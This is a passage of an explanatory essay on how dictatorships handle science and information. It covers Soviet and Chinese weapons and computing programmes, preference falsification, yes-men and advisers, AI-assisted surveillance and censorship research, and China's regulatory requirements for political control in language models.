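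Qian trained engineers, organised research and persuaded leaders that missiles were feasible, but he had help. The Soviet Union supplied missiles and technical assistance until it fell out with China, and China's first ballistic missile, tested in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet one. Many of the programme's other leading scientists had trained abroad. China exploded an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970.

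The last two came during the Cultural Revolution, when Mao and Premier Zhou Enlai kept control of the most important work. In October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* explains that Mao and Zhou had authorised the test, which one American journalist later blamed on Red Guards, the young radicals who were attacking officials and teachers.

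Zhou also tried to shield leading weapons scientists, with mixed success. In June 1968 members of a radical faction beat the missile materials expert Yao Tongbin to death. Zhao Jiuzhang, who had promoted the satellite project from the start, killed himself that October. A CIA report of the period, *The Fate of China's Intellectual Community During the Cultural Revolution*, describes damage to nuclear installations and the arrest of leading scientists. It adds that the number of publications available by subscription inside China fell from 650 in 1966 to 58 in 1968.

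Much of the research behind the successes of 1967 and 1970 was done before 1966, so they don't show that the programme escaped unharmed. China did not fly an intercontinental missile over its full range until 1980. Poverty and technical difficulty may explain much of that delay, but the deaths and disruption are very unlikely to have shortened it.

Qian's own record shows how much success depended on the subject. In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, he argued in a newspaper article that plants could in theory use enough sunlight to multiply grain yields many times over. The article lent scientific authority to wild harvest claims. Missile tests could expose errors in Qian's engineering, but harvest figures came from local officials, who had strong reasons to inflate them.

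### Soviet computers and the campaign against cybernetics

Computing was militarily important, like physics, but also open to ideological attack, like genetics. In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, which treated animals, machines and societies as systems that regulate themselves through feedback. In the early 1950s Soviet philosophers, psychologists and journalists denounced cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience that served American militarism. *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union* counts only about ten hostile publications and quotes a senior science official who recalled that Stalin never opposed the subject. But it also cites the historian Valery Shilov, who argues that even a few attacks from the party's central ideological bodies amounted to an order.

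Meanwhile, engineers were building computers. In 1951 a team of 12 designers and 15 technicians in Kiev completed the MESM, the first working stored-program computer in continental Europe. A secret government decree of January 1950 had already set two organisations to work on larger machines, the Strela and the BESM. Seven copies of the Strela went into military service, and an improved BESM became the fastest computer in Europe, according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*.

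Computer specialists protected themselves by presenting the machines as calculators and not defending cybernetics against its critics. Gerovitch argues that this worked, but that it confined computers largely to mathematical physics and ruled out their use for modelling in biology and sociology. Military demand narrowed their use further, because work on nuclear weapons, missiles and missile defence took up almost all the available machine time.

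It is hard to say how far behind the Soviet Union was in computing at first. In September 1950 Mikhail Lavrent'ev, who directed the academy's computing institute, put the lag at 10 to 15 years. He was trying to rouse his staff, and the figure can't be literally right, since America's first general-purpose electronic computer was less than five years old. Judging by the first Soviet machines, the country had nearly made up for its late start, according to T-invariant (2023). But it had far fewer computers. A secret Soviet report listed 10 in the country at the end of 1954, against 2,319 of various types in the United States.

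Soviet computing fell further behind even after cybernetics returned to favour from 1955, which suggests that ideology was not the main obstacle. By the early 1960s, officials were promoting cybernetics as a tool for building communism. But different organisations designed machines that could not run one another's programs, and the planning system rewarded factories more for meeting production targets than for serving users. Secrecy kept military advances away from civilian industry. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, a leading cybernetician, proposed a national computer network to help manage the economy. The proposal fitted the party's ideology, but ministries fought over who would control the network, and in 1970 the leadership declined to fund it in full.

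In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of compatible computers announced in 1964. Copying promised access to a large stock of existing software and a common standard for Soviet factories. But the first copies arrived in the early 1970s, when IBM had already moved on to newer machines, and the policy drew engineers away from original designs. It probably helped prolong the Soviet lag in computing but didn't start it, since the lag was what had prompted the decision to copy. Western export controls and poor electronic components also held the industry back. Ideology did real damage in the early 1950s, especially in biology and the social sciences, but planning and secrecy seem to be larger causes of the later lag.

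### What the successes had in common

In the most successful programmes, rulers could check the results, official doctrine had little bearing on the technical work, the field had high priority, and researchers could use foreign discoveries. Each of these conditions helped, but each has exceptions.

Beria could see whether a bomb exploded. No official could judge a difficult proof, but mathematics still flourished because mathematicians could check one another's work and officials mostly accepted their verdict. Visible results did not always protect the people who produced them. Kleimyonov and Langemak helped develop rockets that the Soviet army later used widely, but the state still shot them. AI's work is easier to check in mathematics and coding than in political advice.

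It helped if a science didn't conflict with official doctrine, but this wasn't essential. Quantum mechanics survived in the Soviet Union despite objections from Marxist philosophers, because physicists could use the equations at work and profess an acceptable philosophy in public. AI is more exposed to such conflicts than a bomb is, because people can ask it about subjects like Stalin. A government can reduce the problem by exempting some systems from its rules, as China does for those not offered to the public.

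High priority brought money and protection, but it could also be dangerous. Lysenko's promises were so attractive partly because agriculture was a priority too. Priority seems to help most when failures show up quickly, as they do in much AI engineering.

Foreign results saved the Soviet bomb project time, although some of its best work was original. Andrei Sakharov's design for a hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in 1953, was apparently developed without help from espionage. With its copies of IBM computers, the Soviet Union had a proven foreign design and still fell behind. AI developers can learn from published papers and open-weight models, but they also need chips. The Soviet Union began its crash bomb programme without knowing where it would find enough uranium and then found it by prospecting, which is not an option for advanced chips.

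Computing is probably the closest of these cases to AI. A weapons laboratory can work in isolation, but much of the value of a general-purpose technology comes from the many people who find their own uses for it. The Soviet state got the military calculations it wanted from computers, but it was much less successful at spreading computers through the rest of the economy.

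## Why do dictators struggle to get true information and able servants?

Beria could check that a bomb worked by watching it explode, but Stalin had no such test for whether his subjects liked him, whether a province had enough grain, or whether the official assuring him of both was lying. On such questions a ruler depends on reports from people who have reasons to please him. The pressure that makes a population obedient can therefore leave its ruler ignorant and badly advised, even if scientists are spared it.

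### Why a feared ruler can't read the crowd

Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, tells the story of the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities that held music contests began sending him every prize, and some of their delegates begged him to sing after dinner. Nero decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. Because he could command applause, he couldn't learn from it how good his music was.

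The dictator's information dilemma is that repression makes people hide what they think and know, so the more a ruler represses, the less he learns. Wintrobe concluded that power makes a dictator more insecure, since he can't tell loyal subjects from frightened ones. That is also why repression is not enough to keep him in office. In *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, Wintrobe (2001) says that successful dictators repress some groups and rule with the loyal support of others.

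In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) looks at the same problem from the subjects' side. He models preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a political preference that differs from one's private preference. People in the model weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of lying about what they want. Joining the opposition becomes more attractive as more people join it. A government can look unshakeable even when nearly everyone hates it, because nobody wants to be the first to oppose it. If a minor event then leads a few people to oppose it openly, it becomes safer for others to follow, and the government's support can collapse.

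Kuran's evidence is three great revolutions that surprised almost everyone. Sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell in January 1979, a CIA study concluded that the Shah's position was very secure. In the spring of 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace him, privately told associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. Two days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the Tsarina dismissed a general strike in the capital as a "hooligan movement". Louis XVI thought the French middle class was his strongest base of support. Kuran picked these revolutions because they were surprises, so they can't show how common hidden opposition is. But they show that a regime's enemies may be as badly informed as its ruler, which makes Wintrobe's conclusion less certain.

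Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, built a model to check it. A ruler and an opposition both see a public sign of the ruler's popularity, such as a cheering crowd. The ruler decides whether to pay to mobilise the security forces, and the opposition then decides whether to challenge him. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with a probability, q, that rises with repression. If p is the chance that the ruler is popular before anyone hears the crowd, the chance afterwards is:

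p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose p, the chance that the ruler is popular before anyone cheers, is 40 percent, and people always cheer a popular ruler. In a mild regime, where fear makes people cheer an unpopular ruler 10 percent of the time, cheering raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 87 percent. In a harsh regime, where fear makes them do so 90 percent of the time, cheering raises it only to 43 percent, so the ruler learns almost nothing.

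Repression also makes it easier to mobilise, because the security forces are already in place. A mild ruler can believe the cheers, while a very repressive one doesn't believe them but can easily send out the police anyway. The most dangerous position is between these, especially for a ruler who was probably unpopular to begin with. He gambles that his support is real while the opposition bets against it. Gehlbach and colleagues give the example of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian leader, who was visibly shocked when a crowd in Bucharest jeered him in December 1989 and was dead within four days.

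In this model, repression therefore always reduces what the ruler knows, but it doesn't always make him less secure. The model measures only whether he survives. The country can still suffer, because a ruler can be quite safe while knowing nothing about the results of his policies.

### Yes-men

People also tell their superiors what they want to hear where nobody fears prison. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studied ordinary firms in which a boss judges workers by personal impression.

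*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model simply. A boss has a rough estimate of some number and wants a better one, which an employee can get by working harder. If nobody will ever find out the true number, the boss can judge the employee's effort only by how close the employee's estimate is to the boss's own. So the boss rewards closeness, and the employee starts to report whatever the boss probably thinks.

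Suppose a minister believes that a province harvested 100 tonnes of grain, but an inspector visits the fields and estimates 60. The inspector may report 85 in the hope of promotion. The minister then misses most of what the inspector learned, and may also take the report as confirmation that 100 was about right.

The boss can't stop subordinates from conforming just by paying more for good work, because incentive pay is what causes the conformity. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. The desire to conform also tends to centralise decisions, because there is less reason to delegate them to subordinates who mostly echo the boss.

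People have less incentive to agree with the boss when the truth will come out later, because the boss can then reward accuracy. This is one reason Soviet bomb designers could be more honest than the economists who tried to write Stalin's textbook. The economists had little to aim at except Stalin's opinion. Prendergast's model doesn't include punishments as severe as prison camps, but a harsher penalty for disagreeing should make people conform more.

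### The able adviser and the dull one

A ruler could try to solve the problem by hiring able subordinates, who are more useful to him but also better placed to betray him. This is known as the loyalty-competence trade-off. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorship, sets out a small model of why subordinates who are more useful are also more able to betray the ruler.

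A dictator needs an adviser to tell him which threats are strong and which are weak, because ignoring a strong threat can be fatal and countering a weak one is a waste. Every adviser in the model recognises a strong threat. Able advisers also recognise many weak threats, while dull advisers raise false alarms about them.

The plotters offer the adviser a bribe. If he takes it and the threat is strong, the dictator falls and the adviser enjoys his reward. If the threat turns out to be weak, the dictator survives and punishes him. An adviser who thinks a threat is strong will betray the dictator for any bribe larger than:

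punishment × (false alarms ÷ real threats)

An able adviser needs a smaller bribe to betray a dictator than a less able one does, even if he is no greedier and no less principled. The same judgement that makes him useful helps him see when the dictator is in trouble. When he thinks so, he is probably right, so changing sides is less risky for him. The dictator can't deter him by threatening to punish him after a successful coup, because the dictator would no longer have the power to do it.

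Suppose a ruler choosing between a dull adviser and an able one faces 100 threats, of which 20 are strong and 80 are weak. The dull adviser thinks they are all strong and so has 80 false alarms. The able adviser correctly dismisses 60 of the weak ones and has only 20. If an adviser would lose 8 when punished for a failed betrayal, that adviser will accept any bribe above 8 times the ratio of false alarms to strong threats. This threshold is 8 × (20 ÷ 20), or 8, for the able adviser and 8 × (80 ÷ 20), or 32, for the dull one.

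Suppose bribes are equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 10, and countering a threat costs the ruler 1. Suppose also that an adviser who has taken a bribe says all is well, so the ruler does nothing. The dull adviser never betrays the ruler. The able one does so in a fifth of the 40 cases in which he thinks the threat is strong, or 8 cases. In 4 of those the threat really is strong, and the ruler falls.

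| Out of 100 threats | Able adviser | Dull adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Threats the ruler pays to counter | 32 | 100 |
| Times the ruler falls | 4 | 0 |
| Total cost if losing power costs 10 | 72 | 100 |
| Total cost if losing power costs 50 | 232 | 100 |

A ruler should hire the able adviser if he expects a comfortable exile (a loss of 10) and the dull one if he expects a firing squad (a loss of 50). The dull adviser becomes the better choice when losing power is 17 times as bad for the ruler as countering a threat. If the plotters become richer and can offer up to 20, the able adviser betrays the ruler more often, and that threshold falls to 7. More expensive countermeasures favor the able adviser, because false alarms then waste more.

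Harsher punishment also helps. In the original example, raising it from 8 to 10 would make the able adviser completely loyal. This benefit may not last, according to *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026). In its model, a ruler who has executed opponents can expect the same treatment if he loses power. Each round of repression removes an immediate threat but makes losing power worse for him, which moves him from the third row of the table towards the fourth. The model predicts that a dictator may start out with brilliant advisers but later replace them with loyal, less able ones, who give worse advice on everything, including matters unrelated to plots.

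Vladimir Putin's Russia fits this pattern fairly well. Egorov and Sonin note that Putin has given high government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards, and that before invading Ukraine in 2022 he ignored military and foreign policy experts who did not fully support the invasion. But examples are easy to find among wars that went badly. Egorov and Sonin also point out that the United States, a democracy, invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it dramatically underestimated the costs.

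Egorov and Sonin's survey summarises more systematic evidence. Bai and Zhou (2019) found that the Cultural Revolution purged the most competent members of the Chinese elite and replaced them with mediocre people. Mattingly studied 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army and concluded that when leaders worry more about threats at home than abroad, they favour loyal officers over those with combat experience.

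Studies of civilian officials in China since Mao conflict. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) concluded that the party had avoided the trade-off between loyalty and competence by rotating officials between jobs and promoting them from within. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) found that nepotism played a major part in promotions at the very top. Both could be right if the party wants competent people to run provinces but the leader wants friends in the posts closest to him. Such a regime could produce good engineers and administrators but still make poor decisions at the centre.

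### How much bad news to allow

Officials can hide their failures from a ruler more easily than from the people who live with the results. A free press would bring those failures to the ruler's attention, but it would also tell citizens about the ruler's own failures and show them how many others are angry.

Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009) argued that how much press freedom a dictator allows depends partly on oil. A ruler without oil needs a working economy, and so needs to know which bureaucrats are doing their jobs. A ruler with plenty of oil can censor the press, run the country badly and still pay the police. Egorov and Sonin report that in the data, dictatorships with more oil had less media freedom, while oil made no difference among democracies. This evidence is only suggestive, because oil states differ from other dictatorships in many ways, but the theory predicts the contrast with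 democracies.

A ruler can also censor some subjects and leave others alone. In his 2014 work on strategic censorship, Peter Lorentzen modelled a regime that lets journalists investigate low-ranking officials but adjusts how much they may publish according to how tense society is. A story about a crooked mayor helps the ruler discipline the mayor when few people are angry, but when many are, it might show them that they are a majority. Lorentzen also found that the internet could lead a regime to restrict the press more, because the regime already has less control over what people know.

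Chinese censorship, which focuses on collective action, partly resembles this. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) reviews studies showing that censors tolerate some complaints about government performance more readily than challenges to the party's supremacy. But censors also remove a lot of criticism that is unrelated to organising.

A ruler struggles to control exactly what gets censored, because other people do much of the censoring. Talgatova cites a study of Russia in which private media companies disproportionately removed advertisements with anti-regime messages, even though the state had not explicitly told them to. Companies that guess cautiously about what the state wants removed will delete some complaints the ruler would have found useful.

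### What officials hide

The deadliest case of false reporting came in China's Great Leap Forward. In 1958 local officials competed to announce impossible harvests, and the government reported 375 million tonnes of grain, a figure it later cut to about 200 million. The state took grain from the villages as if the reported harvest were real. Estimates of the deaths in the famine that followed range from about 16 million to 45 million.

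It is unclear how many of these deaths resulted from frightened officials. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, found that rural death rates were higher in places that produced more food per person, the reverse of the normal pattern. They argue that this happened because the state took a larger share from regions it expected to be productive and couldn't adjust when harvests fell short. A slow bureaucracy could have made this mistake even if everyone in it had been honest.

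Mao did hear some of the bad news. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao purged Peng and began a campaign against others who shared his doubts. This discouraged people from reporting further problems to Mao, and the famine got worse.

Exaggeration is still common in economic statistics. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth figures for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with satellite measurements of night-time light, which governments can't easily fake. For the same increase in light, more authoritarian countries reported larger increases in GDP. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35 percent, so true growth of 4 percent could be reported as 5.4 percent.

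The gap doesn't prove that the rulers were deceived, since some of them may have ordered the exaggeration and kept accurate figures for themselves. But in China, at least, senior officials have also doubted the figures. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then party chief of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made" and that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead.

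In *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen found more direct evidence that officials withhold information from their superiors. They obtained internal reports from a Chinese agency that monitored online complaints for higher officials, and compared them with what citizens had posted. The agency systematically left out complaints of corruption that implicated lower-level officials or people tied to them by patronage. It mostly didn't invent anything or delete the posts. A superior who read only the reports would have seen nothing wrong with them, although anyone could read the missing complaints online. The study covered only one agency, so it doesn't show how much information goes missing across China.

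### How rulers get around the problem

Dictators know that people lie to them, and the competent ones don't rely on a single source. Chinese leaders send inspection teams to the provinces, receive petitions from citizens, and read internal bulletins in which state media journalists report what they aren't allowed to publish. These methods get information to the top, and their advantage over a free press is that the ruler can learn about a problem without the public learning about it too.

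But they still depend on people with something to lose. Inspectors are more independent than local officials, but there are few of them, and county officials who expect a visit can prepare for it. Petitions contain detailed and often accurate complaints, but local officials look bad when people from their area petition Beijing, so some have sent men to stop petitioners on the way. Journalists who write internal bulletins don't have to worry about public readers, but they still have careers in the party's media to protect. Tolerated criticism helps most on subjects where the ruler and the public want the same thing, such as potholes, hospitals and minor corruption, and least with the ruler's own mistakes.

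An election that the ruler could lose gives better information about the ruler's popularity. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, the best election for a dictator always re-elects a popular ruler and sometimes re-elects an unpopular one through fraud, but rarely enough that a victory still convinces the opposition that the ruler is popular. The more repressive the regime, the more honest its elections must be, because nobody believes any other sign of support. Such elections are also risky for the ruler. Augusto Pinochet in Chile and Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland both had to step down after losing votes they had allowed.

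Secret police can report what people say in private, but Egorov and Sonin point out that a ruler who depends on them has to share power and money with them. A ruler who has them can also still be poorly informed. Putin, a former intelligence officer with large intelligence services, apparently had poor information in February 2022 about both Ukraine's strength and his own army's readiness.

Digital surveillance may not avoid these difficulties. A machine has no career to protect and can read everyone's messages, but people who know they are being watched become more careful about what they write. Talgatova notes that monitoring can itself silence the people who provide information. The ruler would then have the same problem with these messages as Nero had with applause, and the political scientist Eddie Yang has argued that AI trained on such data will have it too.

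## Does AI ease the ruler's information problem or make it worse?

Twentieth-century dictatorships tried to concentrate all information in one place, where officials couldn't process it. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted that AI could turn this weakness into a "decisive advantage", because machine learning finds patterns in huge amounts of data. Farrell (2023), a political scientist, quotes the phrase in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* and argues against that prediction.

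Harari's prediction had some basis. China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, and Law (2026), a former Hong Kong legislator, explains in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that human reviewers could no longer keep up with users' posts. Software can, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) says the cost and labour of mass surveillance have fallen dramatically.

A ruler who uses software also depends on fewer people. In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts says that governments used to struggle to recruit, train and monitor enough people to watch everyone else. Unlike a program, those people also had their own interests, as did the staff of the Chinese agency that left corruption complaints out of its reports. Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, counts this help with disloyal subordinates among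 AI's main advantages for autocrats.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI strengthens a regime. It combines news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with about 3 million government contracts and the records of 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition software.

Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both, so the researchers also looked only at unrest that the weather helped to explain. Thunder or rain can affect whether people protest in one city when there are already protests elsewhere. This raised the estimate to between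 0.35 and 0.38. Police forces that had bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs.

Beraja and colleagues tested whether the technology worked by comparing how strongly protest-friendly weather raised unrest in places with different amounts of police AI. An extra standard deviation of AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and AI combined with extra cameras cut it by about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the police systems made the difference. The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, though, and in two of its four versions it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

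The companies gained too. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of these were for ordinary commercial customers, and the company was about three times as likely to start exporting. In this case, spending on political control helped fund capability instead of reducing it. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) suggests that one reason is that a government can share surveillance data with companies as a kind of subsidy, which they can use to build better surveillance systems. But a count of products doesn't measure their quality, and Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most of these were small inventions.

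The study measures a ruler's control over people rather than the ruler's knowledge of what they think. Police can use facial recognition to identify who attended a protest, but not to count the people who stayed at home and sympathised. If it deters the protest, the ruler is safer but also loses a sign that people are angry. Facial recognition also relies on data that is unusually hard to fake, because a person's face is the same whether or not they like the government, while what they write is much easier to change.

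### The posts nobody writes

A censorship model is usually a classifier that sorts posts into categories such as "allowed" and "forbidden". It learns from examples that people have already labelled. Eddie Yang argues that repression removes the examples the classifier most needs. Frightened people don't write forbidden things, or they write praise they don't mean, and censors delete much of what remains. Yang called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces, and the "authoritarian data problem" in a later abstract, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

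Yang tested the idea on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, the posts came from the start of the covid pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it. Yang also obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity. These scores let Yang simulate a more repressive country by removing posts that frightened users would not have written, and then measure how well AI trained on the rest performed.

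The more repression Yang simulated, the less accurate the AI became at censorship. The drop was largest in a simulated crisis, when users stopped hiding their views. Adding more posts from the censored source barely helped. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China's censors did not control, helped significantly, but the AI was still much less accurate than one trained on the full set of frank posts.

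More of the same data doesn't help. Suppose fear stops a platform's users from posting any calls to march on the capital. Ten months of posts will contain ten times as many jokes and complaints as one month, but still no calls to march.

In calm times this gap does little harm, because nobody is writing the posts that the classifier can't recognise. In a crisis many people lose their fear at once, as in Kuran's model of revolutions. The classifier must then process many posts unlike anything in its training data, just when the ruler most needs to stop them quickly. In November 2022, Chinese protesters against covid lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text to classify. Law cites this as a case of the government reacting slowly to a new form of dissent.

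Human censors can fill some of these gaps. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing whether people might live to 150. Discussion of "150 years old" spiked on Chinese platforms, and then the authorities suppressed it. Classifiers had probably not been trained to treat this phrase as sensitive, but a person can add a phrase to a blocklist in seconds. Law says that AI usually does the first scan and people decide the unclear cases. That arrangement works less well when millions of people start posting new things at once.

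Yang's experiment also has limits. It treats the output of a company's model as correct, but Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in another paper titled *AI-tocracy*, found a notable gap between the decisions of a commercial Chinese censorship system and those of human censors. And the early pandemic posts were not completely frank, since officials in Wuhan had punished Li Wenliang, the doctor who first reported the disease. If those posts were already missing some dissent, the loss from repression may be larger than Yang measured.

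### Would a general model have the same blind spot?

Yang's main result concerns a narrow classifier that learned about dissent from one country's posts. Today's general language models learn from text from around the world before anyone gives them a censorship task. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that such models could learn to detect a kind of text, such as political dissent, from only a few examples. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025) compared ways of predicting which Weibo posts censors would remove and found that BERT, an early pretrained language model, did better than simpler classifiers.

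A model trained on accounts of strikes and uprisings in many countries can probably recognise a call to march even if nobody in the ruler's own country has written one. This is Yang's Twitter remedy on a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues also found that Chinese models can tell criticism from organising, even when they refuse to help with either, which suggests that they already have this ability. So Yang's result about recognising dangerous posts probably applies only weakly to such models, mainly for new slang and new kinds of protest.

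In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data can't solve the problem. This argument is more convincing for a different task, working out what silent people think, because a better model doesn't help when there is nothing for it to read. Yang's 2024 dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, extended the experiments to open-source language models and concluded that authoritarian politics can both enhance and limit AI's usefulness for repression.

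The facial-recognition results also come from older, narrow systems, but they probably carry over better to newer ones. Newer systems should be at least as good at matching faces, and people can't easily hide their faces in public, although masks help.

Finding unknown opponents is harder than identifying known ones because the unknown ones are so rare. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the example of a system that is 99 percent accurate scanning a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It would catch nearly all ten, but would also flag 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. The police would then have to either investigate about a thousand innocent people for every real threat, which would take many human agents, or punish everyone flagged, which would create new enemies. If they made the system less sensitive, they would miss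 more of the ten.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. A more accurate system can still make the trade-off much less severe, though it can't remove it. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, there would be about 100 false alarms, which a police force could easily check. Some rulers also care less about false alarms than the argument assumes. In Truex's interview, the political scientist Jennifer Pan says that Chinese officials tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing a real threat.

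### How a ruler's errors come back as data

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) worry more about data created by a ruler's own mistakes than about missing data. A government decides whom to suspect, and the police arrest those people. Software trained on the arrests then recommends watching the same people, which leads to more arrests and more training data. Because the software looks objective, the ruler takes its results as confirmation of his prejudices.

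Suppose two districts have the same number of dissidents, but the police distrust the first and send 60 percent of their patrols there. If arrests are proportional to patrols, 60 of the next 100 arrests will be in that district. A program that treats arrests as a measure of dissent will rate it more dangerous and may recommend sending 80 percent of patrols there. If the police do so, the district will have 80 of the next year's 100 arrests, and the program's rating will seem to have been right.

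There is evidence of this loop, but it comes from the United States. Pluralistic describes how Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave PredPol, a predictive policing program, records of 2010 drug arrests in Oakland, California. The program's predictions for 2011 pointed to a mainly Black, working-class neighbourhood, while a national survey indicated that people used drugs all over the city. In a simulation in which police followed the predictions, the new arrests made the program recommend the same neighbourhood even more strongly.

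In a democracy, researchers can publish such results and the people affected can protest or sue. Farrell and colleagues argue that the same errors will last longer in an autocracy, where officials share the software's assumptions and critics risk punishment. They didn't test this, and Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims". Autocrats do sometimes notice errors. Xi acknowledged flaws in his campaign against rural poverty, in which some officials had improved the statistics by moving poor people into city apartments.

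Officials with career ambitions still operate the software, so they can distort the information it gives the ruler. During the pandemic, China's "health code" apps gave each person a green, yellow or red code that determined where they could go. In 2022, people with money in troubled rural banks in Henan province tried to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them, Anastasopoulos and Lian write. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the health data would have seen a risk of infection rather than a banking scandal.

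### One model for officials and another for the public

A regime could try to avoid these problems by giving its officials an uncensored model and the public a censored one. This would be fairly easy, since a ministry could retrain an open-weight model to weaken its political restrictions, and China's chatbot rules don't cover systems that aren't offered to the public. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments already run opinion polls whose results only officials may read.

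An uncensored model would fix refusals to answer and gaps in the model's own knowledge. When Roberts tried using DeepSeek to analyse Chinese legal documents, it refused some requests and made mistakes on others, which would be a serious fault in a tool for judges or police. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared older language tools trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with ones trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, and found that the two sets linked ideas such as democracy and freedom with very different adjectives. A government could train its own model on the uncensored source and add foreign social media. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) warns that open societies already supply valuable data for repressive AI in this way.

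But removing censorship from a model can't recover what people never wrote. Suppose a governor asks whether farmers accept a new land policy. An uncensored model can explain why farmers rebelled over land in the past and list the policy's likely faults. If the farmers praise the policy online and curse it only at home, the model can guess that they are angry, but it can't tell how many are or in which villages. Foreign posts are only a partial substitute because, as Law notes, people inside China use different language to discuss politics than people on Western platforms do.

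The governor may also be afraid to pass on an answer that is bad news. Peng Dehuai was right about the Great Leap Forward but lost his post for telling Mao, and he would probably have lost it even if a language model had agreed with him.

A ruler can bypass frightened officials by asking a model directly, and this may be the most useful way AI eases his information problem. The model could compare thousands of local reports and flag contradictions, which would once have required a large, trusted staff. But officials would still have written many of those reports. The engineers who build the model would also have the same incentive as Prendergast's employee, who reports what the boss already believes. If nobody can check the model's answers about the public mood, the engineers' safest choice is to build one whose answers match the ruler's beliefs.

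Chinese platforms already use separate AI systems for censorship, which have to recognise material the public isn't allowed to see. The company model in Yang's experiment was one of these. Cao and colleagues found that the main strength of the system they studied was profiling users and categorising information on a large scale, which is closer to intelligence work than to deleting posts. But these systems are specialised, so they are not evidence that any government has given its officials an uncensored general model.

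## How is political control built into language models, and how well does it work?

A chatbot offered to the public in China has to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which approves public AI services and sets and enforces content rules. Companies have to build the controls themselves. They can change the text a model learns from, adjust its later training, or add filters to the finished product.

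### What the rules require

The main Chinese regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises its demands. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity or social stability. Companies must also use lawful training data, screen for illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it.

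Article 17 covers services that could influence public opinion or help people mobilise. Before launching one, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. The CAC says 238 services completed this filing in 2024. Although it is called filing, Pan and Xu describe the process as government approval.

Companies get a more exact target from a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, and from the national standard based on it, which took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, starting with breaches of core socialist values. A company has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 have to be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500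 that it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of a sample from the first set and at most 5 percent of a sample from the second.

The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national image, so a developer can't pass by teaching the model to refuse everything that mentions the party. The model has to give acceptable answers on many subjects, and the safest way to do that is to use official wording.

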